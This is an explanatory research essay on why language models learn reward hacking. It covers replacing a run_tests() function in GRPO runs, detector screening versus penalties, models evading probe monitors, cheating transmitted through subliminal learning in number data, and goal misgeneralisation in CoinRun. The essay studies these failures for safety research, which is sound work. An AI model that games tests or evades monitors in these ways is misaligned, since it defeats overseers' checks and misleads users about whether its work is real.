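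Follow-up training on the model's own honest answers to neutral prompts might also reverse the effect. In the same example, suppose this training again halves the chance of cheating when *z* is present, from 25% to 12.5%. Removing the cheats lowers *z* from 43% to 36%, and overall cheating falls to 4.5%, slightly below the original 5%. But the model would still reason about passing the tests more than three times as often as it did originally. Filtering also reduces *z* by less as the model gets more honest, because it removes *z* only when *z* leads to a cheat.

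*RL-STaR* (2024) gives this some theoretical support. It analyses a simple case with two reasoning steps and two possible states at each step, in which a model repeatedly trains on those of its own samples that reached the correct answer. Incorrect reasoning that happened to end in a correct answer becomes rarer with each round. The model keeps generating new samples, so the result doesn't show what would happen with longer training on a fixed set of answers.

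### Did anyone predict this?

Alex Turner first suggested that accurate labels might still produce cheating, an idea he took from his earlier work on what rewards do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that people misunderstand reinforcement learning when they treat the reward as a goal the trained system will adopt. If someone walks to a pizza shop because they think it's nearby and their friends are there, the pleasure of eating strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens the thought "this pizza will be rewarding" only if they had that thought on the way. The essay is about algorithms that apply the policy gradient directly, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

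Turner called the experiment a win for this view. Training rewarded GPT-4o-mini for honest code but also for having considered special-casing, and the model then both considered special-casing and cheated more often. He admitted he hadn't predicted that specific outcome. He had asked which assumptions people make about reward hacking, noticed that they usually blame a flawed reward, and wondered whether a model could learn to cheat even with perfect feedback. He also claimed that before 2022 few people thought the reasons behind an action affect what a model learns from being rewarded for it.

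Critics disputed this claim. One pointed out that goal misgeneralisation describes systems that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons, and that safety researchers were discussing it well before 2022. But goal misgeneralisation doesn't predict this result, because a goal of special-casing would not have produced the honest answers used in training. Reasoning about special-casing did not help the model produce those answers, and the model learned it only because it appeared in the same responses.

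Another objection is that Turner was at most explaining the consequences of a standard method, the policy gradient, to people who had overlooked them. This is closer to the truth, since the derivation above uses nothing that was new in 2022. But the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether cheating will rise, because small changes to the invented numbers in the example would make it fall. Someone had to suspect that the reasoning could outweigh the honest answers and then run the experiment, and Turner deserves some credit for that, even if his essay did not contain a precise prediction.

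In a separate dispute, gwern argued against Turner that trained systems do pursue reward for its own sake under a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader's question on LessWrong. The experiment can't help settle this, because fine-tuning gave GPT-4o-mini no reward to pursue, and the explanation doesn't require the model to want reward or even to know that it is in training.

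### Written reasoning and internal computation

The essay claims that the internal process that produces a model's text affects what the model learns from training on it, even if the text stays the same. This is easy to confuse with a weaker claim, that the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer affects what it learns from training on that answer. The weaker claim could be true without the stronger one because a network may have several internal ways of producing the same sentence. Training strengthens whichever is easiest to strengthen, and that may differ from the one that originally produced the sentence.

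The experiment is evidence for the claim about text. GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing the tests partly because a system prompt told it to. Recontextualised training removed that prompt, so the original process couldn't simply repeat, and training had to make the same words likely in some other way, such as through a general habit of paying attention to the tests. The result for GPT-4o is clearer evidence, because its cheating rose even though it was trained on traces written by GPT-4o-mini, which no process inside GPT-4o had produced.

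The claim about text has only indirect support, because Azarbal and colleagues varied the prompt and the model but not the reasoning. The claim about computations is harder to test. When developers fine-tune on a fixed set of responses, the update depends on the prompt, the text and the current parameters, so two identical responses produce identical updates, whatever led to each. The reasons behind a response can matter only when the model trains on what it has just written. The process that produced the text is then active during the update and is probably the easiest to strengthen.

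A proper test would need two models that write the same traces and code for different internal reasons. Researchers would reward both for honest answers and then compare how often each one cheats. Building such a pair would be difficult because researchers would have to show that the models' internal reasons differ even though their outputs look the same.

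## What happens in reinforcement learning when every cheat is caught?

If a detector catches every cheat during reinforcement learning, cheating stays rare but may not stay at zero. In one experiment, dropping the caught responses from training let cheating creep up to 0.9%, while penalising them held it near zero. The rewards were accurate in both cases. Unlike the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, this one kept the prompt the same and involved no reasoning traces.

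The result comes from a coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe in detail in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They published a first set of runs in December 2025 and a larger set in November 2026.

### A test function the model can replace

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve medium and hard programming puzzles from LeetCode with its reasoning mode switched off. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. It didn't mention that the environment had a loophole. If a response defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests. The model could then pass by writing a run_tests() that did nothing, printed results without checking them, or tested for the model's own wrong answer.

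A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for properly formatted code, and an honest solution could always earn the full 3.5. In the vowel task, by contrast, only special-casing could pass every test, so a model might have special-cased because it was confused about what the user wanted.

The researchers counted a response as a cheat if it passed its own version of the tests and failed the real ones. A response that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a cheat.

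They trained the model with GRPO, which stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 responses pass the tests and get a reward of 3.5, while the other 12 get 0.5. The average reward is 1.25, so before the division each passing response has an advantage of +2.25 and each failing one has −0.75. A cheat that passes gets the same +2.25 as a real solution. If all 16 responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

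In the December runs, each training step used 16 problems, or 256 responses, and training lasted 200 steps. Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of responses. With the loophole open and no detector, it learned to replace them within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models then cheated in about 79% of their answers to test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The researchers changed the name of the test function in these final evaluations, so the models had not simply learned to write a function called run_tests().

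### Dropping the cheats or penalising them

Because the researchers had the real tests, they could build a detector that was always right by their definition. They used it either to screen out cheats or to penalize them. Screening removed each cheat from the group, so the cheat had no effect on the update. The penalty subtracted the 3 points that each cheat had gained by passing its own tests.

The models cheated in 0.9% of their answers after training that screened out cheats, and in about 0%, like the original model, after training that penalised cheats. The researchers had expected a perfect detector to eliminate cheating with either method. In the screened runs, however, responses that replaced the tests became more common, even though training never included a successful cheat. The researchers suggested that screening removes cheats but leaves related behaviour that can indirectly promote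 cheating.

This effect is very small. The researchers ran each method three times and sampled ten answers to each of 113 test problems in each run, or about 3,400 answers per method. A rate of 0.9% is about 30 of those answers, compared with about 2,700 when there was no detector. Three runs are also too few to measure such a small rate precisely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same kind of coding environment, reports no significant increase in cheating under its best interventions and stresses how much results vary between runs. The growth in test replacement during training is better evidence of a systematic effect than the 0.9% rate is.

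### A group of 16 responses

A small calculation shows how screening could produce this growth. It follows the researchers' description of the two methods, but they did not publish it, and the numbers of responses are invented. The example group contains four cheats, four correct answers that also replace the tests, and four correct and four wrong answers that leave the tests alone. For simplicity, a response scores 1 if it earns the 3 points for passing and 0 if it doesn't. This rescaling doesn't affect the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The table omits the division, which would change the size of the numbers in each column but not their signs.

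| Responses | No detector | Screening | Penalty of 3 points | Penalty of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cheats | +0.25 each | removed | −0.50 each | −1.25 each |
| 4 correct, tests replaced | +0.25 each | +0.33 each | +0.50 each | +0.75 each |
| 4 correct, tests left alone | +0.25 each | +0.33 each | +0.50 each | +0.75 each |
| 4 wrong, tests left alone | −0.75 each | −0.67 each | −0.50 each | −0.25 each |
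| **Total for replacing the tests** | **+2.00** | **+1.33** | **0** | **−2.00** |

The policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of every part of a response in proportion to the response's score, so the bottom row shows whether training makes replacing the tests more or less likely. Without a detector, the value is strongly positive. Screening reduces it but leaves it positive, because every response in this group that replaces the tests and passes screening is correct. The wrong answers that leave the tests alone all stay in the group and count against that behavior.

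Screening removes the answers in which replacing the tests was a cheat, so replacing the tests looks more reliable than it is. The model learns that answers with their own run_tests() tend to do well. It then writes that function more often, including on problems it can't solve, where the result is a cheat. Reasoning about the tests had a similar effect in GPT-4o-mini. Both behaviors appear in honest answers, so training reinforces them along with those answers, and both make cheating more likely later.

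The penalty's effect depends on its size. If a caught cheat scored −1 in these units, training would push against replacing the tests, as the last column shows. That score would require a penalty of 6 points in the experiment. The researchers used a penalty of 3 points, which only cancelled the gain from passing. A caught cheat therefore scored 0.5 points, the same as an honest wrong answer, which makes the push exactly zero in this group.

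With either screening or the 3-point penalty, training favours replacing the tests if responses that do so are correct more often than responses that don't. Only responses that remain in the group count, and under the penalty all 16 remain. If replacing the tests doesn't affect whether the model solves the problem, both kinds of response are correct equally often and training favours neither. Test replacement started at 0.09%, so not favouring it may have been enough to keep cheating near zero.

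Two details of the experiment could change the numbers for screening. The first is that some responses replace the tests and then fail even their own version. The detector doesn't flag these as cheats, so they pass screening with a low reward and count against replacing the tests. If two of the four cheats in the example had failed in this way, the push would fall from +1.33 to +0.57. If all four had, it would be zero, though a test function that does nothing is hard to fail. The second detail is whether GRPO calculates the group's average before or after screening removes the cheats. The researchers write that they removed the flagged samples from the reward distribution, which suggests that the average is calculated afterward, as the table assumes. If the average included the cheats, the remaining correct answers would still have a positive advantage of 0.25 each.

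The calculation also suggests why the growth was slow. A run of 200 steps contains 51,200 responses. At the original rate of 0.09%, only about 46 of them would replace the tests or try to. The model initially solved about 20% of its training problems, so perhaps nine of those 46 would be correct and earn a high reward. As replacing the tests becomes more common, there are more such responses to reinforce, so the push toward it gets stronger. The December runs have no results beyond 200 steps, so it is hard to say whether cheating would have levelled off near 0.9% or kept rising.

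### Was the detector really always right?

The detector matched the researchers' definition of a cheat on every response, but under that definition, a correct answer that replaces the tests is honest. Someone who reads the code might disagree, because a correct solution doesn't need to replace the tests, and a designer who noticed it would probably want the model to stop. As with GPT-4o-mini's 146 honest answers, the labels were right about whether a response cheated but did not record another feature of the response that mattered.

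A simple fix might therefore be to flag every response that replaces the tests, whether or not it solves the problem. One result from the December runs indirectly supports this. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It classified only 80% of responses correctly during training, yet when the researchers used it to assign penalties, cheating ended at 0% in all three runs. In each run, at most ten responses tried to replace the tests without counting as a full cheat. An artificial detector with 90% accuracy did worse, with an average of 15% cheating after training. The researchers speculated that the probe was detecting precursors of cheating. If so, some of its apparent mistakes may have helped by penalising behaviour that leads to cheating later.

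The penalty gave 3.5 points to every correct response and 0.5 to every well-formatted wrong one, including cheats. The model would have earned the same rewards with the loophole closed. Screening also gave only accurate rewards, but it withheld them from the cheats, so the model got no signal that replacing the tests had failed. Since every label the model received was correct in both cases, the difference between 0.9% and 0% came from which responses had a label.

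That equivalence makes it harder to explain why models trained with the always-right detector, by either method, solved significantly more problems than models trained with the loophole closed. This surprised the researchers, who wondered if the closed-loophole models had a similar bad habit that was hard to spot. The prompts also differed, since only the open-loophole version mentioned run_tests().

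### Detectors that make mistakes

To simulate less accurate detectors, the researchers randomly flipped some of the always-right detector's verdicts, reducing its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also tested the probe and a language-model judge. In most runs, cheating either stayed very low or rose to 40–60%. Across all five detectors, cheating exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs.

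Screening with a poor detector can fail because it removes too many responses. In one run, the probe eventually screened out more than half of each batch. The few cheats it missed then made up much of what was left, and because correct answers were also rare, those cheats strongly influenced the update.

A penalty can fail because it is too small. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the detector catches 90% of cheats. A caught cheat earns 0.5 points and a missed one earns 3.5, so cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. The penalty failed this way in one of the three penalty runs at 90% accuracy. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1. But larger penalties do more damage when the detector flags an honest answer by mistake. Even with the 3-point penalty, models solved about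 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than models trained with screening at the same detector accuracy.

In the November runs, Wong and colleagues trained each version ten times, for 400 steps each time. More accurate simulated detectors led to less cheating. The researchers also compared the reward for cheating with the reward for an honest attempt, which may or may not succeed, rather than the reward for a wrong answer. When cheating tends to start, the model solves about 35% of problems, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points on average after allowing for false alarms, compared with 0.8 for cheating. On a problem the model has no chance of solving, however, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5 points, so cheating still earns more.

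This may partly explain why problem difficulty matters. Without a detector, every run on the standard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy, partly because models learned to evade them. The researchers therefore recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe.

### Accurate rewards without a planted loophole

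All of these runs had a loophole open, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning on accurate rewards causes cheating by itself. The runs with the loophole closed are a better test. In those runs, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same problems for 200 steps, rewarding correct code and using tests that the model could not replace. They then evaluated it on problems where it could replace the tests, and it cheated in about 0% of answers.

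One reason for caution is that Qwen models may be unusually slow to develop a general tendency to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and finding it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. Its fine-tuning experiments suggested that a tendency to cheat spreads across coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family.

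Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a similar control on gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They mainly studied whether a model's trained character survives reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite behaviour. They first trained the model to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game evaluations. One version of the constitution said to follow the rules because they had been assigned to the model, and another justified them by appeal to American interests.

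As a control, they gave both models 50 steps of reinforcement learning on SWE-smith, a set of bug-fixing tasks. Before grading each attempt, they restored the original tests and test settings so the model could not pass by editing them. They then measured cheating on two benchmarks of impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the task description. As in the vowel task, no correct solution can pass these tests, so a model that passes must have cheated.

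| Model | Impossible-SWEbench, after accurate rewards | Impossible-LiveCodeBench, after accurate rewards | Impossible-LiveCodeBench, after training in hackable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | Fell | Stayed at 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules based on American interests | Fell | Rose to 6.4% | 13% |

On Impossible-SWEbench, which is closer to the bug-fixing tasks used in training, accurate rewards reduced cheating in both models. The only increase on these two benchmarks was the second model's rise to 6.4%, or about 13 of 204 tasks. That is half the rate the same model reached after training in environments that rewarded cheating, and more than one would expect if accurate rewards were harmless. But Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per model, and the first model showed no increase.

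Cheating also rose on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks where the prompt includes how a grader will score the answer. One task is to write a thank-you note whose score depends on how many times it uses phrases like "grateful". The assigned-rules model gamed the scoring in 23% of its answers before the control training and 30% after it.

The bug-fixing rewards might not have been perfectly accurate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the test suites used as rewards for code naturally accept some wrong programs, and accept the same ones every time. Restoring the tests prevents a model from editing them but doesn't make them stricter. If SWE-smith's tests accepted some superficial fixes, the model could have learned from those fixes that passing the tests is enough. The same objection applies to the LeetCode tests, although the closed-loophole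 models there showed no sign of having learned this.

Another possibility is that further training weakened the effects of the earlier character training. Before the bug-fixing control, both models almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, as their constitution specified. Afterwards they did so 59.5% and 77.0% of the time, although fixing bugs has nothing to do with that preference. The effect of the rule against gaming evaluations could have weakened in the same way. That would fit the increase on School of Reward Hacks, where gpt-oss-20b cheated more often before its character training than after it. It can't fully explain the 6.4% cheating rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, because the original gpt-oss-20b cheated on only 3% of those tasks. Khursheed and colleagues did not run the control on the original gpt-oss-20b. Running it several times on that model would help separate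 these explanations, because the model has no character training to lose.

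## Can training data with no visible trace of cheating pass it on?

A model can become more inclined to cheat after training only on lists of numbers, if a cheating model wrote the lists and both models started from the same base model. Each list can be a correct answer to its prompt, and a person reading it would find nothing about cheating. This effect is called subliminal learning. Azarbal and colleagues found that it could not fully explain their own result, but newer work shows that it can transmit cheating even when the training data contains no visible reasoning.

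### Owls in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue short sequences of numbers. They threw away any completion that contained more than numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what remained, without the prompt about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it now tended to answer "owl". Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning, but not between models built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

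Shuffling the numbers within each response removes the effect, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They compare the teacher to a random network that turns a preference for owls into a slight, meaningless change in the numbers. A student can recover the preference from that change only if its own network would have turned the same preference into the same change.

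This matters because developers often train models on the outputs of other models, a practice known as distillation. A developer who distils a model that cheats would naturally remove the examples of cheating first.

### A step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem.

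The core of the argument is short. The version here follows from equations in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a simplified network. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

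step ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

The part of this step that points towards the teacher is its inner product with Δ:

Δ · step ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The step is zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on that input.

A student can move towards its teacher overall without picking up a particular trait. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and cheats more when *b* is higher. Training raised the teacher's *a* by 0.3 and its *b* by 0.1. If the numbers the model writes depend on *a* + *b*, the student's step raises both parameters by 0.4η, and it cheats more. If they depend on *a* − *b*, the step raises *a* by 0.2η and lowers *b* by 0.2η, so the student cheats less. It has still moved towards the teacher, because the dot product of the two models' changes, 0.3 × 0.2η − 0.1 × 0.2η, is positive.

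The theorem also requires the teacher's change to be small, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the student's first update, so later steps are not guaranteed to stay aligned. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs as they are. Removing some of the prompts doesn't affect the result, which holds for each input separately, but removing some of the answers changes what the student imitates, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt, like the one prompted to love owls, because the two then have identical parameters and Δ is zero.

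### Cheating at chess

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a teacher model could pass on a tendency to cheat through numbers. They used a chess benchmark in which a model can beat an engine only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Their teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, steered by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. They searched for a vector that made the model hack, and the steered teacher won 90.6% of its games.

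The teacher then continued number sequences. The researchers kept 100,000 completions that followed the requested format and trained three students on them. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B hacked in 10.9% of episodes. Afterwards, two students each attempted or carried out hacks in 62.5% of episodes, and the third did so in 50%. With 64 episodes per student, each student's rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, much less than the increase.

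To test whether training on numbers alone makes a model behave worse, the researchers also trained students on numbers from the unsteered model and from models steered with random vectors of the same strength. These students hacked in at most 7.3% of episodes, so the increase came from something specific to the cheating teacher's numbers.

However, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens at each position, instead of learning from ordinary text. If the teacher gives the digit 7 a probability of 40% and the digit 3 a probability of 35%, the text contains only the digit it picked, but a student trained on the probabilities also learns how likely the other digit was. Developers who distil their own models can use these probabilities, but someone training on text collected from another company's model usually can't.

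Dubiński and colleagues report no chess students trained on text alone, but another of their experiments suggests how much the difference between text and probabilities matters. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, and again trained students on its numbers. Students trained with probabilities from about 90,000 sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time on average. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million sequences to reach 17.0%, and fell back to 8.5% by the end of training. Neither group ever answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name, so a test without female names would have missed the behavior.

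Text alone was enough to pass on a skill in an easier case. A teacher trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, and training on these answers raised students' letter-counting scores from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% in the best set-up. The students could already count letters a little, which may have helped. Current models already cheat a little too, so text from a cheating teacher could plausibly make them cheat more, but the chess experiment doesn't establish that.

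### Scores from a biased judge

In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own responses, so a teacher's text never enters the data. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can still pass to the student through the scores. The students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote strings of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the same base model as the student, but with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the log-probability the judge gave each string. After 80 steps of GRPO, they compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

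The student's preference moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 46 versions of the experiment, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were small; a typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named in their answers rarely changed. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, which is good evidence that the scores transmitted the preference. They detected no transfer from judges built on other models.

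Kim and Choi then gave judges a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's view of its own manner had moved towards the judge's preference in four of the 12 versions and the other way in two. Kim and Choi did not test a judge that likes cheating. It's also unclear how much these effects depend on the judge liking anything. Telling a judge that it hated an animal left its preference for larger or smaller numbers mostly unchanged, so the animal's name may have mattered more than the attitude.

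Whether such scores are correct labels depends on what the designers wanted from the strings. If all strings in the right format were equally good, correct labels would give them the same reward, and the student couldn't learn the judge's preference. By that standard, the judge's scores are slightly wrong, although nobody would notice the errors by inspecting the scores.

Small errors can matter in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers and gives four of them 0.90 and four 0.91. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had succeeded. A developer might reasonably consider scores correct if they are accurate to within 0.01, but in this group the entire update comes from the judge's quirks. Pass-or-fail rewards from reliable tests avoid this problem because equally good answers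 get identical scores.

### An artefact or a copied direction?

Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the weights. The researchers found that preferences passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and not at all when they trained every weight. They suggest that a model with limited capacity to learn the teacher's numbers directly may reproduce them by adopting the preference that caused them.

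The effect in these experiments also depended heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, compared with 12.9% with an empty one.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes that the student copies a direction in the teacher's activations. A prompt about loving cats shifts those activations roughly as a steering vector would, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student can imitate the numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats in conversation. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students also didn't acquire preferences for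 animals whose vectors couldn't steer the original model, such as raccoons and frogs.

These accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also saw no preference transfer when they trained every weight, which they attribute to weaker copying of the direction. LoRA could make the copying strong enough to notice. But it isn't necessary for every kind of subliminal learning, since the small image classifiers that Li and colleagues describe show the effect without it.

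The accounts do give developers different reasons to distrust a content filter:

| Account | A filter is likely to fail when | The trait is unlikely to pass when |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank artefact | The developer trains with LoRA at a suitable rank, and later prompts resemble those used in training | The developer trains every weight, or later prompts differ |
| Copied direction | Steering can produce the trait in the base model, and training uses an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately | The models have different bases, or no steering vector produces the trait |

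The chess result fits the copied-direction account well, because a steering vector made the teacher cheat. This also makes it an easy case, and a teacher that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning would be a more realistic test. The students were trained with LoRA, as the other account requires, but they learned from short number prompts and then cheated in long chess games, where they could reason before acting. That is a much bigger change of setting than an altered system prompt, so the effect is probably less fragile than the animal experiments suggest.

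Some abilities can pass to a student even when no single steering vector fully reproduces them. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector scored 0% and the student scored 11.1%.

Neither account settles how much subliminal learning contributed to the cheating that Azarbal and colleagues saw in GPT-4o-mini. They fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

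### What a filter can certify

If a model disposed to cheat writes some training data, a good content filter can check that no example contains a detectable cheat or plan to cheat. This check is useful, but a student with the same base model may still inherit the disposition from data that passes it.

A stricter filter of the same kind wouldn't fix this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) kept a misaligned teacher's answers only if a language-model judge scored their alignment at 60 or higher, though only scores below 30 counted as misaligned. This margin removes doubtful answers, but the judge still reads answers one at a time, and a cheating teacher's influence may appear only as a slight shift in probabilities across thousands of acceptable answers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing behaviour back to individual training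 examples is also unreliable as a filter for subliminal learning.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They fine-tune copies of the base model on several datasets from the same teacher and search for a direction in which the weights of every copy change. That direction is likely to reflect the trait, since the skills taught should vary more than the trait does from one dataset to another. Exaggerating the change can reveal what the trait is, even if nobody knew to test for it. The method worked when the trait was a preference for a particular animal, but it always returns some direction, and a person has to work out whether that direction reflects a real trait.

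Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is simpler. Dubiński and colleagues found that a Nemotron model learned nothing about letter counting from the Qwen teacher's answers, though it could learn the task directly. If the teacher and student must share a base model, developers can use the control from the chess experiment. They would train one student on the suspect model's answers and another on the original model's answers to the same prompts, then compare how often each cheats.

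## Can a model fit every correct label and still learn the wrong rule?

Subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait. A model can also learn a bad rule without such a teacher, because many different rules usually fit the same set of correct labels. Which of these rules the model learns therefore depends on the training method and on chance.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0). Alice's own preferences correspond to weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, so it acts as though she likes expensive flights and night flights. The table shows her first choice and then a new choice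 with invented prices.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night (she booked this) | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the flight Alice booked highest in both of her past choices. She took the only non-stop flight each time, so almost any weights that penalise stops heavily enough will fit. On the new choice, the assistant books the flight she would like least, even though every label it was given was correct.

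A model that fits every correct label but learns the wrong rule is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training. Shah and colleagues count a model as competent if a little tuning would get it to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Their definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally. It excludes models that simply break, which matters because a competent model can do more damage. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random.

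### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they hadn't seen. The character starts on the far left, dodges obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin on the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was accurate throughout. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

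An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small gap could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent's average reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence.

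Even "run to the end" is an ambiguous description of what the agent learned, because each level ended at a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. Their training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The two networks had learned different wrong rules from the same accurate rewards.

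Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins everywhere. However, the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In a maze game where an agent had to reach cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

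In these experiments the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variation, since many things stay fixed during any training run. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports progress with a method that selects training environments by the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. An agent that always runs right has high regret when the coin is behind it, so the method would favour those levels, but only if the pool of possible levels contains some.

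Armstrong and colleagues tried to add as little new information as possible. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, received no rewards there, and formed two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person then looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose between them. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But the result suggests that a single extra label can be very useful if it distinguishes between the possible rules.

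### When the labels do favour the intended rule

In the original CoinRun training levels, running right always worked. With a few counterexamples, only the intended rule would fit every label, but a model may still not learn that rule. Image classifiers often rely on a background that usually predicts the label, even when the object's shape always does. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains how this can happen in very simple classifiers.

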